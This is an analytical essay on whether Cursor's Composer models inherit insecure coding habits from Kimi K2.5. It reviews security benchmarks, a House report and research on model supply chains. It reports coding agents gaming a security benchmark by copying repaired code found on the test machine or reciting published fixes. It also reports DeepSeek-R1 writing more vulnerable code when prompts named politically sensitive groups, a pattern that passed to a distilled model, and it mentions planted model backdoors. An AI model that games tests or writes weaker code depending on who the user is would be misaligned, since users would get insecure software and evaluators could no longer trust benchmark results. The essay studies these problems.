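Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor chose it over GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 after testing each model's programming knowledge, its ability to follow a file through many edits, and its accuracy in predicting Cursor's private code. Kimi did best on the first test and DeepSeek on the other two, but Kimi also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. None of these tests would show whether a model has insecure defaults, such as hashing passwords with MD5.

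Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 a base model but does not specify whether it began training Composer from a version that had only been pretrained or from the finished model that Moonshot released. If it used the finished model, Composer may have started with tendencies from Moonshot's post-training as well as its pretraining.

During reinforcement learning, the model worked on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and was rewarded for code that was correct, concise and consistent with software engineering principles. Following those principles might lead it to choose bcrypt over MD5, but Cursor doesn't list security among them.

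Cursor's scoring could affect choices between programs that work equally well. Like GRPO, it compares several attempts at the same task. Standard GRPO then divides each attempt's distance from the average reward by the group's standard deviation, but Cursor left out this step to avoid inflating small differences. Suppose ten attempts at a login page all pass, and the five that use MD5 earn 0.01 more because they are shorter. Each attempt is 0.005 from the average and the standard deviation is also 0.005, so dividing would give advantages of +1 and −1, as large as if half the attempts had failed. Without the division, the extra 0.01 would still favour MD5, but with one hundredth the effect of passing rather than failing.

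The second detail is a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt uses, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each further unit of effort adds about (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty. With the invented values k = 1 and q = 0.5, the increase is 1 at the start of a task and 0.1 after 99 units. Looking up which hash suits a password would therefore add the most to the penalty on short, easy tasks. Nobody outside Cursor can say whether the penalty changed how Composer writes password-hashing code.

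During reinforcement learning, Composer 2's scores improved both on average and on the best of several attempts. Rush suggests in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the model was learning new solutions, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that training mostly made existing ones more frequent. But new solutions can be as insecure as old ones, and neither measure distinguishes secure solutions from insecure ones.

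Cursor also ran Kimi K2.5 in its own agent software, which lets a model search a project, edit files and run commands. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's engineers) | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (bugs in open-source projects) | 65.1% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on the command line) | 47.3% | 61.7% |

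Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual in a different set-up, so much of Composer's gain on that test could come from Kimi being less suited to Cursor's agent. Cursor had other tests for code quality, vague requests and interruptions, but reports no measure of code security for either model.

### Composer 2.5 in the Agent Security League

The closest thing to a public security result for this line of models is a score for the later Composer 2.5 on SusVibes, the set of 200 tasks that Kabanov also used.

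Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the tasks in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* from security fixes in 108 open-source Python projects. They restored each project to the version just before the fix and had an agent delete the feature that contained the flaw. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature without hinting at how to build it. The task is to write the feature again, which takes about 170 lines on average in a project of about 160,000 lines.

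The project's own tests then check the result. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the old, vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. This means that in every task, a human programmer had once written code that worked but was insecure. The tasks are therefore harder than ordinary programming, and the scores don't measure the share of everyday code that is insecure.

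One task is to write the function in the web framework Django that checks a password against its stored hash. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that returned immediately if an account had no usable password. Its result was correct, but the response came back faster than for a username that didn't exist. An attacker could use this timing difference, which a check for weak hashes would have missed, to find out which usernames were real.

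Zhao and colleagues also ended each request with a general reminder about security. Their scores therefore don't measure insecure defaults in the strict sense.

The Agent Security League, on Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* page, ranks combinations of a model and an agent on these tasks. Composer 2.5 in Cursor, dated May 2026, ranked eleventh of 21 entries for security in June 2026. Its code worked on 75.4% of the tasks but was both working and secure on only 14.0%.

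Those percentages match 135 and 25 tasks out of 179, so the score probably covers fewer than 200 tasks. If the 179 tasks are independent, the 95% confidence interval for 14.0% is roughly 9% to 19%. Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor also produced working code on 75.4% of tasks and had a higher secure score, 20.7%, but without a task-by-task comparison, even that gap could be due to chance.

Endor Labs has already revised the result once. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Composer 2.5 first scored 78.3% and 16.3%. Some scores in the league had been too high because agents found a repaired copy of the code on the test machine or a model reproduced the original fix from memory. In one case, a model's code contained the same comments as the published fix, although the request hadn't mentioned them. The old scoring method had also passed some programs that failed the relevant security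 test. Composer's first scores fit 130 and 27 tasks out of 166, so part of the fall may reflect a different set of scored tasks.

Endor Labs confirmed 182 cases of cheating across the league, 137 of which involved recalled fixes. The revised table lists seven cases of any kind for Composer 2.5, compared with 23 for Claude Opus 4.8 in the same agent. If Composer's base model, Kimi K2.5, learned a fix in pretraining, Composer might inherit it and look more secure than it would on an unfamiliar project.

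The agent software affects scores too. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% for security in Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code, while Gemini 3 Pro scored higher in Claude Code (9.5%) than in Cursor (5.6%). Endor Labs also sells a security tool for coding agents and advertises it beneath the ranking, so it benefits when agents in general score badly, but it has no obvious reason to favour one model over another.

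### The missing score for Kimi

The June ranking doesn't include Kimi K2.5 in any agent, so Composer 2.5's score can't show whether it inherited Kimi's vulnerabilities. Composer scored 14.0% in Cursor. A lower score for Kimi in Cursor would suggest that further training had made the code more secure, and a higher one would suggest the reverse. Even if both models scored 14.0%, they could have failed on different tasks. Cursor's technical report covers only Composer 2, so it doesn't show what changed in training between that model and Composer 2.5, the version that Endor Labs tested.

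Zhao and colleagues did test Kimi K2, an earlier model in the family, in three agents. It is tempting to use those results instead.

| Model and agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 in SWE-agent | 22.5% | 6.0% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 in OpenHands | 37.0% | 9.0% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 in Claude Code | 43.5% | 8.0% | 18% |
| Composer 2.5 in Cursor | 75.4% | 14.0% | 19% |

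The last two rows don't establish that Composer kept Kimi's habits almost exactly, nor do the first and last establish that it became less secure. Cursor didn't start from Kimi K2, Endor Labs scored the tasks differently, and a model that solves three-quarters of the tasks will have solved many that Kimi K2 never got working.

To reduce this last problem, Zhao and colleagues also compared results only on tasks that all the systems being compared had solved. On tasks that Claude 4 Sonnet solved in all three agents, its code was secure 8.9% of the time in SWE-agent, 10.4% in Claude Code and 19.4% in OpenHands. The model's parameters were the same each time, so the choice of agent alone roughly doubled the rate. Comparing Kimi in one agent with Composer in another would mix any such effect with the effect of training.

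Cursor could remove most of this uncertainty with fairly little effort. It has already run Kimi K2.5 in its own agent to compare how well the two models program, and it could run the SusVibes tasks the same way.

### A pattern that passed from DeepSeek to Llama

There is more direct evidence that a different kind of weakness can pass from one developer's model to another's. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one line of background about who the code was for.

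CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without added background. The rate rose to 27.2% when CrowdStrike told it that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail that had no bearing on the tasks. In another example, R1 hard-coded secret values when asked for payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, but wrote a secure program when the same request left out that background.

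CrowdStrike also repeatedly asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. In 35% of the results, R1 hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. A similar request for a football fan club's site led to less severe flaws, but CrowdStrike doesn't report how often those flaws involved password hashing.

A language model judged the code in the main experiment. It agreed with a human reviewer about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge could see the political background, which might have influenced its verdicts.

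In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter on the legal and security site Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike picked out the worst results. The 27.2% comes from one very specific scenario, and Uren assumes that requests mentioning Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings did less badly. The objection has some force because CrowdStrike tested 121 wordings. It collected five answers to each of 50 tasks for every wording, so 27.2% is 68 answers out of 250. If the true rate had been 19% for every wording, the highest of the other 120 would still have reached 27.2% about one time in ten.

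Chance is a less convincing explanation for the overall pattern. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all of which the Chinese government treats as sensitive. But it doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons, and it doesn't publish the rate for each wording, so outsiders can't tell how large the typical effect was.

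CrowdStrike then tested DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on answers written by R1. CrowdStrike found that this model behaved largely as R1 did and was often even more sensitive to the political background. Its parameters came from Llama, so it can't have inherited the pattern through R1's weights. Distillation most likely passed the pattern on through R1's answers.

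CrowdStrike doesn't report results for the original Llama model, tested with the same wordings. If that model had already written worse code for Tibet, distillation would have preserved the pattern instead of adding it. The comparison did include a Western open model with 70 billion parameters, but CrowdStrike doesn't name it. CrowdStrike also gives no figures for the distilled model, so "more sensitive" could mean a difference of one point or ten.

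It is also unclear what the Llama model learned from R1's answers. Those answers may have included careless code in political contexts, which the Llama model learned to reproduce. Or the model may have learned only the attitude R1's answers expressed towards the subjects, with worse code as a side effect. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause was emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has unexpected bad effects elsewhere. Training R1 to follow Chinese political rules could have linked certain names with negative behaviour in general.

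If that explanation is right, the pattern began in R1's post-training rather than its pretraining, so it isn't an inherited insecure default like the habit of using MD5, which appears in responses to ordinary requests. The case still suggests that replacing the base model might not be enough to remove ordinary insecure defaults if a developer then trains the new model on the same teacher's answers.

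The consultancy Booz Allen later tested Kimi K2.5, Composer's starting model, along with four other models. For *What's in America's Code?*, it told all five that they were writing code for a US federal agency. Three of the four Chinese models then wrote more vulnerable code, and one of them produced 130% more vulnerabilities. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, showed no change. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs because models refused so many requests. It also used just eight coding tasks, so the differences between models may depend heavily on which tasks it chose.

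Booz Allen didn't test Composer. Finding no effect would have been consistent with Composer inheriting Kimi's habits, but also with it losing most of them. Comparing the two models' refusals might be more useful, since some of Kimi's cited Chinese law. If Composer refused the same requests in similar words, it would have kept at least that part of Moonshot's training, though this wouldn't show where its cryptographic habits came from.

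### The House report on derivatives

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its foreword warns that a company can download, adapt and rename a model and, without disclosing its origin, build it into other products, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior."

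Nobody can test whether a product inherited its base model's insecure defaults without knowing which model it was built on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), House committees found that Composer 2's origin became public only after an independent developer identified Kimi as its base model. DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 Chinese model families to more than trivial use.

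A model built on another doesn't always keep its defaults. Further training can change individual defaults almost completely, for better or worse, as ordinary instruction tuning did with StarCoder 1B's password hashing and RSA keys in He and colleagues' experiment. A model with as much further training as Composer may keep some of its base model's defaults and lose others, and we can't tell which just from knowing the base model.

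The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a press release, describes an investigation into where the models came from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them. It doesn't list a before-and-after test of code security. Bot Mutiny, which had read about 20 of the report's 50 pages, says that the committees cite research in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Such results are evidence about derivatives only if someone tests the derivatives as well as the released models, as CrowdStrike did with the Llama model.

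The committees' fifth finding, that the models' security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss, is narrower and better supported. R1 would have looked unremarkable on a test without political background, since Uren notes that its rate was 19%, compared with 16% for a Western open model.

If models do pick up behaviour from the outputs they are trained on, some insecure defaults in Chinese models could have come from American ones. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cite US agencies' assessment that six Chinese developers had trained on American models' outputs on an industrial scale. A record of a product's base model would not show this influence, just as the word "Llama" in a model's name reveals little about what the model learned from R1.

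Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, reports that Cursor may drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk. If Cursor then trained a different base model in a similar way, outsiders could compare the new Composer with the old one in the same agent. Insecure choices that both models made would more likely come from Cursor's training than from Kimi, although any two models trained on public code will share some habits.

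### Unsafe model files

Research on model supply chains doesn't provide the large-scale evidence that these cases lack. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 vulnerable models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, into other people's software and into further models. They counted a model as vulnerable if a security scanner had flagged it as unsafe to load or run. Most of these models aren't known to write insecure code, and many don't write code at all. The flagged model with the most direct descendants, YOLO11, recognises objects in images.

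The scanner looks for three kinds of threat: instructions that run as soon as someone loads the model file, which Python's `pickle` format allows; hidden changes to the model's structure that produce harmful output when a certain input appears; and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. The second kind could make a code model write insecure programs, but that flaw would be planted rather than learned from public code.

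Nguyen and colleagues found that 136 of the flagged models had served as the starting point for 419 others, and that the scanner had also flagged 43 of those, or about 10%. The 16,977 flagged models were only about 1.2% of the 1.4 million model collections the scanner's database covered in April 2025. The figures come from different dates and the scanner may have missed some descendants, but the gap between the two rates suggests that unsafe files pass from one model to the next.

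Threats in a model's file format pass to its descendants differently from how a coding habit would. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had 24 descendants, of which four had moved to a safer file format and the rest had kept the old one. Changing the format removes the threat without altering the model's parameters, so a code model would choose the same hash functions and key lengths as before, and could still use insecure ones such as MD5.

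The method could still help researchers find sibling pairs. Nguyen and colleagues traced the descendants through a Hugging Face tag that names each one's starting model. Researchers could use the same tag to collect code models and their starting models, then test both on the same tasks. But the tag exists only where someone has filled it in, and this search wouldn't find a private model like Composer.
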